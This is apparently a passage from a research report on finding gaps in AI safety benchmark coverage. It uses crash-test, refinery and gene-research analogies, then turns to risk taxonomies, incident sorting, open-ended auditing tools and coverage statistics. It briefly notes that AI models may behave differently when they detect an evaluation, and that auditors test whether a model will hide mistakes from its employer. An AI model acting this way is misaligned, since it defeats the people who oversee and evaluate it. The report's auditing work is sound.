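The most telling evidence came when IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Manufacturers also sell many of these models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and driver-side tests there hit what is the passenger's side in the US. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had tested only the left side. The RAV4 thus protected its passenger's side only in the type of crash that testers had run on that side. Two vehicles are a very small sample, but the result rules out the idea that the RAV4's right side was weaker in every crash.

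This evidence doesn't show that manufacturers made the passenger's side worse, because IIHS had no earlier passenger-side tests of these models. The passenger's side may have stayed the same while the driver's side improved. Even then, passengers would have lacked a protection that manufacturers knew how to provide, and a buyer who saw a "good" rating would have had no reason to suspect that it was missing.

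IIHS responded by rating the passenger's side as well as the driver's. In 2017 it made a good or acceptable passenger-side rating a condition of its highest award for 2018, and ten of the 13 midsize cars it tested rated good (*Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side*, 2017). The improvement on 2016 is hard to interpret, because the earlier tests covered small SUVs and manufacturers may also have been preparing for a crash test that the government was considering. The April 2018 results allow a closer comparison, although most of the models were again different. Five of seven small SUVs rated good, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018). By 2023 virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested rated good on both sides. IIHS now publishes the lower of the two results as the vehicle's score, according to its *Current models*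 criteria, so a vehicle with a weak passenger's side can no longer score well because its driver's side is strong.

After adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, IIHS found that drivers of vehicles rated good on the driver-side test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger, because US crash records do not identify them and the study had to count all frontal crashes together. The study left out the passenger-side test because the passenger seat is so often empty, so it cannot show how many lives that test saved.

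Frontal crash tests had a similar gap in the back seat. In 2022 IIHS put a second dummy behind the driver in its 40% test and crashed 15 small SUVs, all of which had rated good in the original version. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that only two rated good in the new version and nine rated poor. The back seat had once been safer in this kind of crash, because the greatest danger was the front of the vehicle collapsing onto the people there. Stronger structures largely solved that problem, and manufacturers added airbags and better seat belts in the front but less often in the back. As a result of these improvements in the front, belted passengers in the back of vehicles from 2007 onward have a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in front. IIHS added a dummy that could measure this difference 27 years after its first frontal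 test.

Manufacturers have again started to respond. IIHS (2026) now requires a good result in the updated test for either of its two awards. The Honda HR-V and the Tucson, which both rated poor in 2022, have since won the higher award. No minivan has qualified this year, although families buy minivans largely for the back seats.

### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's Texas City refinery went back to their trailers after a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol had overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The gauge showed less than nine feet of liquid and falling, while the real level rose to 158 feet. The liquid erupted from a stack that opened to the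 air, and an idling truck ignited the vapour.

In refineries, personal safety concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and similar harms to individual workers. Process safety concerns keeping dangerous substances contained so they don't leak, burn or explode. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its US refineries. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the panel credited BP with significant improvements in personal injury rates, but found that it had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety".

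One number could not measure both kinds of accident because they have different causes. Handrails and driving rules prevent falls and collisions but do nothing about a faulty gauge. The two kinds of accident also happen at very different rates. Izundu reported in the oil industry's trade press that US refineries had 1.5 work-related injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees in 2004, compared with 6.6 in manufacturing as a whole. That made refining look more than four times as safe as the average factory, but almost all the cases in such a figure come from everyday accidents.

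Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 30 injuries a year, and better training cuts this to 20. Over the same period, poor maintenance raises the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1% to 3%. If an explosion would kill 15 people, the expected number of deaths from explosions triples, from 0.15 to 0.45 a year. In 97 years out of 100 there would still be no explosion, and the managers would see that the injury rate had fallen by a third. That rate would be accurate, but it doesn't measure the risk of an explosion.

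The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. It carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite a history of fatal accidents there, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. A low injury rate could therefore reassure a company's managers and make an outside inspection less likely.

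The missing indicator was one of many causes. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, listed others in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007). BP had ordered a 25% cut in its refineries' fixed costs in 1999 and asked for another 25% in 2004. One person ran the controls of three units. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and an alarm that should have warned them did not sound.

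BP's leaders also had other evidence of the danger. A 2002 study found serious concerns about a major accident at the site, and a business plan for 2005 listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk. BP tracked some measures relevant to process safety, but according to the US Department of Energy's (2007) summary of the Baker panel's report, its managers did not understand or accept what these implied about the risk of a major accident. New indicators alone might therefore not have changed their minds.

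The injury rate still seems to have affected where managers directed their effort. The CSB found that BP's managers tried to improve safety between 2002 and 2005, but they worked mainly on slips, falls and vehicle accidents while process safety kept deteriorating. The multitask model would predict this, but a single accident cannot show how much difference the choice of indicator made, especially since investigators examined it knowing how it ended.

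After the explosion, the CSB called for process safety indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers of indicators. The first two tiers suit nationwide public reporting, and companies use the other two internally. The standard includes lagging indicators, which count failures that have already happened, and leading indicators, which show that defences are weakening before an accident. According to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in 2025, BP began to track fires and explosions, equipment leaks, flammable gas releases, oil spills, and overdue inspections and tests.

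Small failures happen far more often than disasters, so they can give a warning in time. Before the Texas City disaster, the same unit's disposal drum had released flammable vapour at least eight times, and the refinery investigated only three of those releases. But leading indicators depend on accurate records. The refinery's maintenance software let staff close a work order without doing any repair, so a count of overdue repairs would have left out any that were skipped this way.

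The CSB's review presents the new standards as progress but gives no accident rates from before and after, so it does not show that they have prevented explosions. The lesson also did not spread quickly within BP. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, officials from BP and the drilling company Transocean were aboard, partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that led to missed work.

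### Which genes biologists choose to study

Human genetics has no payment scheme or official rating that determines which genes biologists study, so it is the closest of these cases to AI researchers deciding what to benchmark. Even so, in a typical body of research, about 5% of protein-coding genes account for half of the publications.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tested whether a gene's own properties could predict how much attention it gets. They collected 430 chemical, physical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict the number of publications on each of the other 10%. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match.

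Just 15 of the features gave almost the same accuracy, with a correlation of 0.61. They include the gene's length, how much of its product is found in various tissues, and whether its protein repels water. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily a gene can be studied with traditional methods. For example, a protein that cells make in large quantities is easier to detect than a scarce one.

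This is good evidence that ease matters, but a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the rankings. Some of the 15 features may also indicate a gene's importance. Several measure how well people or cells tolerate damage to a gene, and biologists have good reason to study genes the body cannot do without.

To separate the two explanations, Stoeger and colleagues compared the attention genes received with signs of their importance, such as links to human traits in large genetic surveys. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as others to show these signs, but they received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. This comparison suggests a mismatch but doesn't measure its size, because the two ratios measure different things and nobody knows exactly how much attention an important gene deserves.

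Research funding followed a similar pattern. Stoeger and colleagues used the genes' features and the history of research on related genes in animals to predict how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Adding 3,176 pieces of information about links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease information alone gave 0.43. How easy a gene was to study and how familiar it already was therefore predicted NIH spending better than its links to disease did.

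Past research reinforces these choices. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature published in 2015. Early studies of a gene produce tools and background knowledge that make later studies of it easier. The imbalance can persist even after the neglected genes become easier to study. Of all genes, 27% had never been the focus of a full publication, although databases held information that could help someone plan an experiment on 83% of those. Similarly, an AI risk that was too expensive to score when researchers needed human readers may still lack a benchmark after AI models can do the reading, because nobody has a dataset to start from.

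Modern experiments can examine thousands of genes at once, which should have helped correct the imbalance in which genes get studied. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) investigates three possible reasons the imbalance has persisted. The experiments might rarely pick out understudied genes, the scientists who run them might find such genes but leave them out of their reports, or later researchers might ignore the ones that are reported.

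Richardson and colleagues examined 909 studies of four types. In 148 studies of gene activity, the experiments identified 18,295 genes, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, fewer than 1%. The full list was about as well studied as human genes in general, but the 161 were much better studied. Later papers that cited these studies also focused on well-studied genes. The understudied genes therefore dropped out after the experiments found them and before the scientists published their results.

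The pattern was weaker in genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a trait. The typical gene these studies identified was already better studied than 75% of all genes, so part of the imbalance existed before anyone began writing up the results. The choice of method can also favour familiar subjects.

Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically earned more citations than papers on popular ones. Scientists who avoid obscure genes might therefore be wrong if they do so because they expect fewer citations. Among papers reporting the large experiments, there was no significant relationship between naming unfamiliar genes and citations.

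Convenience is a more plausible motive. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 factors that might influence which genes scientists highlight, and 33 were associated with that choice in at least one type of study. Among the yes-or-no factors, the best predictor was whether a widely used catalogue offered a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in experiments) for the gene. Cause and effect may partly run the other way, because laboratories tend to make plasmids for genes they are already studying.

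Titles and abstracts also don't fully show which genes researchers paid attention to. An author who finds thousands of genes can name only a few there, and may discuss others in the body of the paper. Richardson and colleagues could not tell whether scientists dropped the unfamiliar genes when they planned follow-up experiments or only when they wrote the abstract. They suggest a controlled trial in which abstracts would name some of the genes at random.

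Funding unusual work has not been enough to change the pattern so far. Stoeger and colleagues found that research under NIH grants for exploratory and innovative projects showed almost the same imbalance as the rest of the literature. They propose stable, long-term support for scientists who pursue unpredictable subjects, because such projects can be risky early in a career.

Richardson and colleagues offer a cheaper remedy, for use when scientists are choosing which genes to study. Their free app takes the list of genes from an experiment, shows how much research exists on them, and lets scientists filter the list by what their own laboratory can study. An early version drew their attention to *Sfpq*, a gene nobody had studied in connection with ageing, and this led them to hypothesise that long genes become less active as vertebrates age. They published evidence for it in 2022, and two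 other groups reported the same pattern within months. The example is encouraging, but it comes from the people who built the app, and they have not shown that using it changes which genes other scientists choose.

### What the cases show about cause, and how AI testing differs

These cases do not all support the same conclusion about what measurement does, because researchers had very different things to compare.

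| Case | What researchers could compare | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| General practice | Paid and unpaid activities, before and after payment began | The earlier improvement would have slowed anyway |
| Crash tests | Two sides of the same vehicle | Unavoidable asymmetry, and chance in single crashes |
| Texas City | Injury records and other evidence at one company | Cost cuts, fatigue and ignored warnings |
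| Gene research | Thousands of genes at once | Genes that are easy to study may also be important |

Only the general practice study has before-and-after figures for unrewarded work, so only it can suggest diversion, in which people give unmeasured tasks less attention than they otherwise would. The crash tests are better evidence that designers respond to the exact conditions of a test, but the untested side may only have lagged behind. An AI risk that merely lags needs its own test, but if work on tested risks is drawing effort away from it, developers may also need to put less weight on the existing scores, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested for bonuses.

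AI developers can check this more easily than carmakers because an old model still runs exactly as it did when it was released. Suppose a model's score on a well-tested risk rose from 70 to 95 between two versions. An auditor could write a new test for a neglected risk and run it on both. If both versions scored 60, that would suggest that progress on the neglected risk had lagged. A fall from 60 to 50 could indicate diversion or a side effect of training, while a rise to 75 would mean that the model had improved on the neglected risk without a test for it. Much else changes between versions, so one pair of models could not establish the cause. The same result from several developers who had tested different risks would be much stronger evidence.

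A rise to 75 is quite possible, because training a model to behave better in one situation may improve its behaviour in others, whereas stronger steel on the left of a car doesn't protect the person on the right. For instance, the best methods in the automated-researcher study by Chen and colleagues also worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, although these tested the same kinds of failure. The crash tests therefore don't show that every untested AI risk is as bad as the RAV4's passenger side.

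AI developers also face different incentives from GPs and carmakers. GPs were paid a set amount for each point, and carmakers could advertise an award. A high safety score may bring an AI developer customers or prestige, but no comparable scheme pays it per point. Developers are probably more like biologists, who followed existing tools and literature even though nobody paid them to choose one gene over another. Gene research therefore suggests that coverage of AI risks could become very uneven even without leaderboards.

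AI testing is harder in other ways. IIHS could find the gap in the back seat by studying real crashes, because the authorities record road deaths whether or not any test covers them. Records of harm from AI are much less complete, and some of the most serious harms on a risk list have never happened. Some AI models may also behave differently when they detect an evaluation, which a car in a crash test cannot do.

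AI auditors could also copy a check from the gene studies with little change. Red-teamers often explore a model's behaviour broadly and may find failures that fit no existing benchmark. An auditor with access to their notes could list every kind of failure they found and see which ones the developer's public report mentions. If jailbreaks made up a tenth of the findings but most of the report, some of the gap would come from what the developer chose to report, and another benchmark would not close that part.

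## Choosing the list of risks and finding what it leaves out

Biologists can measure which genes their field neglects because they have a nearly complete list of human genes. Nobody has such a list of AI risks, so an auditor has to choose among lists that people compiled for different purposes. The gaps the auditor finds can depend on which list they choose.

### Three lists and how people built them

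The broadest of the three is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for published frameworks that classify AI risks, found 74 that met their criteria, and copied out 1,725 risks in their original wording. Many entries overlap because different frameworks often describe the same risk. The current edition is Version 4. Version 1, from August 2024, drew on 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

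The Repository's Domain Taxonomy groups these risks by type of harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Benchmark auditors will mostly need the domains, but the causes can expose gaps within a domain. For example, a set might contain thirty privacy tests in which someone deliberately extracts personal data, but none in which the model reveals it by accident.

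Instead of drawing on research, AIR 2024's compilers extracted its risks by hand from eight government frameworks from the EU, the US and China, and from 16 policies from nine AI companies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) presents this grounding in regulation and company policy as the main difference from earlier taxonomies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark that uses the list, describes its four levels, with four broad categories at the top, then 16, then 45, and 314 specific risks at the bottom.

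The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a much shorter list of risks. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The final text of its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations this chapter covers.

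The four risks are a minimum. Companies that sign the Code also agree to compile a longer list of their own, based on five broad types of risk that include public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then decide which of those risks are systemic. An auditor who checks only the four named risks is therefore using a shorter list than the Code requires.

MIT's list suits a broad first search for gaps, because people with very different concerns wrote the frameworks behind it. AIR 2024 suits an audit of what a chatbot will help its users do, and its 314 categories are narrow enough to write test questions from. The Code suits the developer of a very advanced model who wants to know whether tests cover the most severe outcomes.

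### One risk, three results

Suppose shopping agents from several companies negotiate with one another and end up colluding on prices, though each behaves acceptably when tested alone. A developer has tests for every other risk on all three lists, but none of those tests involves two AI systems interacting.

| List | Where this risk belongs | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, 24 subdomains | It has its own subdomain, "Multi-agent risks" | 23 of 24 covered |
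| AIR 2024, 45 third-level categories | No category is about AI systems interacting | 45 of 45 covered |
| EU Code, four specified risks | It appears only among the sources of risk | 4 of 4 covered |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the subdomain to include conflict, collusion and cascading failures, so the auditor finds a category with no tests in it. With AIR 2024, the auditor would have to find a match among the 314 specific risks or classify the case by the damage it does. If the agents leaked customers' data to each other, for example, the auditor might file the case under privacy. But tests of a single model would already have filled that category, so the auditor wouldn't see the gap.

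The gaps an auditor finds using the Code depend on how much of it they read. An appendix lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems, and interactions between AI systems, as possible sources of systemic risk. Companies have to consider these sources when they compile their own lists of risks, so an auditor who follows the whole procedure should notice that the tests leave them out.

Only 7% of the 74 frameworks behind MIT's list, or about five, discuss multi-agent risks. If the researchers had missed those five, the list might have had no multi-agent category. The broadest framework covers 20 of the list's 24 subdomains, but the average covers only eight, so an auditor who adopted a typical framework would not look for risks in the other 16.

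### What a list inherits from the law

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the Repository, used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 governance documents cover the same 24 subdomains. The five subdomains covered by the fewest documents were AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, centralisation of power, and environmental harm. Security flaws, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency had the most coverage.

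Researchers often discuss three of the five risks that governance documents rarely cover. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier edition of the Repository, found centralisation of power in 41% of its 65 frameworks, environmental harm in 38% and the devaluation of human effort in 35%. A list based on law would tend to leave these three out. The other two, multi-agent risks and AI welfare, appeared in 5% and 3% of the frameworks, so a list based on research could easily miss them as well.

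Legal duties influence what companies test. If an auditor also takes the list of risks from the law, a risk that legislators overlooked can be missing from both the tests and the list, and the audit will not show the gap.

The ratings are rough. Most of the documents are US federal texts in English, and many are proposals that never became law. The language model also tended to rate documents as covering a risk when they only used governance vocabulary. This may have inflated the figure for governance failure, but it does not explain why multi-agent risks scored so low. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an earlier round in which AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort also ranked lowest. That round used largely the same documents, so it is not independent confirmation. Before it, the researchers had compared five language models with six human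 reviewers on only six documents.

### Adapting a list for an audit

A more detailed list of risks leaves more categories with no test questions. Suppose a set of 600 questions covers 40 of the 45 third-level categories in AIR 2024 (89%) but only 150 of its 314 specific risks (48%). An auditor who chooses the level of detail after seeing the results can make the same tests look thorough or poor, so it is better to choose the level beforehand and report coverage at both. The finest level also leaves few questions for each risk, since 600 questions average 13 per third-level category but fewer than two per specific risk.

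**Overlapping categories.** A test of whether a model can write malware could go under MIT's subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons or its subdomain for dangerous capabilities. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, which keeps the totals simple but can make a related subdomain look empty. An auditor can instead give each test a main label and, where needed, a second one. The auditor would then call a subdomain empty only if no test has it as either label.

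**Risks that benchmarks can't measure.** MIT's list includes rising inequality and inadequate regulation, which nobody can measure by questioning a model. Evidence about inequality has to come from sources such as employment and wage data. An auditor should mark such categories as needing other evidence, because they will stay blank however many benchmarks a developer runs.

Some broad risks can be broken down into things a tester can try. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) separates each risk from the mechanisms that produce it. For example, a model can leak personal information by revealing what someone typed into it, by reproducing its training data, or by passing one customer's data to another. Eticas, the auditing firm behind the taxonomy, has tests for the first two mechanisms and records that it has none for the third. An auditor who listed leaks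 as a single item would have counted the whole risk as covered. Eticas keeps most of its other mechanisms private, so outsiders can copy the method but cannot check how complete the firm's list is.

**Names and versions.** Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance. An auditor therefore needs to work from definitions and record which version of a list they come from. Recording only a risk's number isn't safe, because numbering can differ between versions. In the 2026 article on the Repository, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the project's website reverses the two. If an audit recorded only "no tests for 4.2", a developer could end up fixing the wrong gap.

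What a list of risks covers depends partly on who had a say in it. The MIT team searched only for documents in English and asked experts, including people who had written existing frameworks, what it had missed. AIR 2024 reflects the concerns of governments and companies. Company policies often forbid certain uses of a product, so a list based on them is likely to describe deliberate misuse better than accidents. Companies, civil society groups and independent experts commented on drafts of the EU Code. Yu and colleagues recommend also asking the communities a system affects whether the test scenarios match the harms they experience. A hospital auditing a chatbot could ask nurses and patients to read its list of risks before the tests begin.

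Most audits can reasonably start with MIT's 24 subdomains plus any risk the law requires the developer to assess. The auditor can then split the subdomains that matter most for the product. Any category that does not apply should stay in the published list with the reason for excluding it, so that readers can tell it was not overlooked.

### What 210 benchmarks look for

A list of known risks can show which ones lack tests, but not whether anyone is looking for new risks. Yu and colleagues examined that question in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the proceedings of major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with a preprint archive, for papers that mentioned "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant papers and classified the remaining benchmarks in batches.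 After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to confirm this.

They sorted the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management tool named after the former US defence secretary. It classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| | Benchmarks | What they test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
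| Known knowns | 170 (81%) | Documented failures, with established methods | Toxic language in response to fixed prompts |
| Known unknowns | 33 (16%) | Risks that people expect but do not fully understand | Automated searches for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns | 5 (2%) | Problems that other researchers understand but safety testers overlook | Poor performance on data unlike the training data |
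| Unknown unknowns | 2 (1%) | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | Unexpected behaviour when several models interact |

The search terms probably exaggerate the imbalance. Benchmark authors have to know what they are looking for before they can write a scoring rule. Researchers who explore a model without a fixed target may call their work red-teaming or auditing, and the search would have missed any paper that never used the word "benchmark". The counts therefore show that published benchmarks rarely test for unforeseen risks, but they don't show that few researchers look for them.

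Reading papers until no new patterns appear is a reasonable way to discover what kinds of benchmark exist, but it does not make the sample representative. If the search favoured some kinds over others, reading 50 more papers from the same search would not correct the percentages.

### Can anyone label a test of an "unknown unknown"?

The smallest category is the hardest to apply. Reporting a risk makes it known, so a coder must judge whether people knew about it before the work began, and the answer depends on whose knowledge counts. One of the two benchmarks in this category comes from Perez and colleagues, who used language models to write tests. Yu and colleagues credit it with discovering unanticipated sycophancy and instrumental subgoals, which are aims that a model adopts as steps towards other aims. But AI theorists had predicted instrumental subgoals years earlier, so another coder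 could reasonably have put that benchmark among the known unknowns.

It is just as hard to tell a new risk from a new example of an old one. An automated search for jailbreaks may find an attack that nobody had imagined, yet Yu and colleagues class such searches as known unknowns because people already knew that jailbreaks were possible. If the known risk is described broadly enough, almost any discovery counts as an example of it.

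Two authors first practised on ten benchmarks and compared their labels. The whole team then divided up the work, and a second author checked each label. They settled disagreements by discussion, but their account of the process does not include the initial agreement rate. Readers could learn little about such a rare category from an overall rate anyway. If two coders each placed two benchmarks in it, with none in common, they would still agree on 206 of the 210 labels, or 98%.

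The large counts are therefore more reliable than the small ones. If ten of the 170 benchmarks classed as known knowns belonged elsewhere, their share would fall only from 81% to 76%. But if 2% of the other 208 benchmarks were really unknown unknowns, the number of unknown unknowns would triple from two to six. Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

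Auditors could replace the label by asking whether a benchmark's method could report a kind of failure that its designers did not specify in advance. A study in which people read conversations and describe whatever seems wrong could do so, but a test that checks only whether the model refused could not. Auditors can answer this question from the benchmark's description, without reconstructing what everyone knew at the time.

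### Sorting incident reports

An auditor can use reports of real-world harm to find risks missing from a list. The auditor tries to match each report to a risk on the list, then studies the reports that do not fit.

Slattery and colleagues used a similar procedure to build their Domain Taxonomy, though they sorted published risks instead of incidents. They first tried to sort the risks into an existing list of six areas of risk from language models. The risks that most often didn't fit involved failures of AI systems themselves, security vulnerabilities, and competition or poor governance among the people developing AI. The team added or changed categories and tried again until all the relevant risks fit.

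Most entries that don't fit the list do not reveal a missing risk. In the finished version, 219 of the 1,725 entries still did not fit the Domain Taxonomy, either because they gave too little detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. An auditor should expect something similar. Suppose 340 of 400 incident reports fit the list and 60 do not. On a second reading, 30 of the 60 are too vague to classify, and 15 describe events in which AI played no real part. Of the remaining 15, nine involve AI agents from different companies obstructing one another's work. Those nine justify a new category, while the other six can wait for the next round in case similar reports arrive.

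The procedure fails if coders force every report into the nearest category. A coder could easily file a report of agents obstructing one another under "unreliable performance", and then nobody would read it again. To prevent this, coders can describe the harm in one sentence before they look at the list, then record whether the match is good, poor or absent. The auditor should read the poor matches together with the reports that have no match.

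Existing collections of incidents can save much of the work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that classifies reported incidents by domain, cause and type of harm. The Repository also includes two frameworks that other teams built directly from incidents, one from 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI and the other from 135 incidents involving chatbots. But a classification does not show how poorly a report fitted its category, so an auditor looking for missing risks still has to read some of the original reports.

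Incident reports overrepresent harms that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on a particular system. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice may make the news, while a slow loss of skill among thousands of workers may never be reported. Records of near misses help to some extent, and under the EU Code companies should take near misses into account when they identify risks. But neither kind of record will include a catastrophe that has never happened or come close to happening.

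### Open-ended auditing of models

Auditors can also look for unexpected behaviour before it harms anyone. The EU Code requires open-ended testing alongside conventional evaluations, partly to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Human red-teamers have long done this kind of testing, but they can hold only a limited number of conversations. Since 2025, AI models have taken over some of the testing.

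Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as one to find out whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. An AI auditor then plays the user, invents the documents and software the situation requires, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A second AI model scores the transcripts. Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 instructions on 14 models. Bloom, which Anthropic released that December, starts from a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Bloom can therefore add tests to a category that has few, but Petri searches more widely and has a better chance of finding a missing category.

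Both tools reflect their users' assumptions. Researchers choose the starting instructions, and a judge that scores only deception and sycophancy will not report other problems. The AI auditor may also share blind spots with the model it examines, particularly if the same company trained both. Auditors can reduce these problems by using models from several developers, including instructions that don't target a particular risk, and asking the judge to describe anything odd before it assigns scores.

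People should also read a random sample of transcripts, including ones the judge labelled harmless. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, someone who reads 100 has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and someone who reads 300 has a 95% chance. The reader must also recognise it as a problem, which is harder when nobody has described it before.

Grouping transcripts by similarity can help an auditor choose which ones to read closely. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Ghosh and colleagues in which prompts that shared labels such as "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. Some apparently harmless prompts also drew harmful answers and fell into groups with known unsafe ones. An auditor can compare such groups with the list of risks and examine any that match no category or span several. The groups are only a guide, since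 software may sort texts by style or topic instead of by harm.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

However long auditors search, they need some idea of how much they are still missing. The Good-Turing formula, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives an estimate:

share of future observations that will be of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations

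Suppose an auditor sorts 500 incident reports into 60 kinds, 25 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report will describe a new kind of incident is 25 ÷ 500, or 5%.

To see why this works, suppose the auditor sets aside one of the 500 reports. Its kind will be missing from the other 499 only if it was the sole example. That is true of 25 reports, so each of those 25 would have introduced a new kind if it had arrived last. The next report should have about the same chance, 25 in 500, of introducing a new kind.

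The estimate's margin of error depends partly on how many kinds appeared exactly twice. If 12 did, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 2% to 8%. The auditor could fairly conclude that the list captures most reported incidents, but not that it is almost complete.

The formula assumes that reports are independent random draws from a stable mixture of incidents, and real reports violate this in several ways.

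- **Duplicates make the estimate too low.** If news sites reported ten of the 25 unique incidents twice, and the auditor counted every article, only 15 kinds would appear once in 510 reports. The estimate would fall to 2.9% although the auditor had learned nothing new.
- **New technology also makes it too low.** Reports about chatbots cannot show how often agents with access to bank accounts will fail in new ways.
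- **Deliberate variety can make it too high.** Red-teamers who avoid repeating themselves will produce many findings that appear only once, even if ordinary use would rarely produce them.
- **Selective reporting changes what the estimate means.** If people seldom report slow or private harms, 5% describes future reports, not future harm.

The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor divides the risks. If the auditor merged the 60 kinds into 15 broader ones and only two of those appeared once, the estimate would drop from 5% to 0.4%. For MIT's subdomains, the formula would give an unseen share of zero, because even the rarest, AI welfare, appears in two of the 74 frameworks. That zero is misleading. The researchers had adjusted the subdomains until the risks in those frameworks fitted them, so it is very little evidence about risks that all 74 overlooked.

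Similar reasoning limits what Yu and colleagues could conclude when new patterns stopped appearing. Suppose the last 50 of their 210 benchmarks revealed nothing new. That would be good evidence that new patterns are uncommon, but weak evidence that none remain. If those 50 were a random sample, up to about 6% of similar benchmarks could still contain a new pattern, at 95% confidence.

The formula also doesn't estimate how many kinds are missing or how severe they are. An unseen share of 5% could consist of one fairly common kind of incident or a hundred rare ones, and any of them could be trivial or catastrophic. For harms too rare to appear in any sample, auditors have to reason about how they might happen. The EU Code calls for companies to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and an auditor can go through these scenarios and check whether the list covers each step.

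## Sorting test questions into risk categories and counting them

Once auditors have a list of risks, they read the test questions, or have an AI model read them, and count how many fall under each risk. They read the questions themselves because a benchmark's title is a poor guide to its contents. A general knowledge exam may include a few questions about explosives, and a benchmark with "safety" in its name may contain only insults in English.

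Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues made an early count of this kind at Google DeepMind in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They sorted the evaluations by six areas of harm, by type of output, and by whether each one examined the AI system alone, people using it, or its effects on society. Three quarters of the evaluations dealt with text. Only four evaluations dealt with audio, and they found none for video. There were 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but 60 of those covered only text and 17% were about gender and occupation.

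Weidinger and colleagues warned that a high count of evaluations cannot show that a risk is well covered, but they called the absence of evaluations "a clear signal" that nobody can currently evaluate it. The second claim is a little too strong, because their collection depended on what one group of people knew and left out methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI. A risk with no evaluations listed might only have been one where the group had missed something.

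### The procedure

A larger audit follows seven steps.

1. Fix the set of benchmarks, including the version and the parts of each one, before labelling anything.
2. Choose the unit to count, which can be a whole benchmark, a task within it or a single question.
3. Write labelling rules that define each category and give examples of what belongs in it and what doesn't.
4. Have at least two people label a sample independently, and measure how often they agree.
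5. Have an AI model label the same sample under the same rules, and compare its labels with theirs in each category.
6. If the agreement is good enough, have the model label everything.
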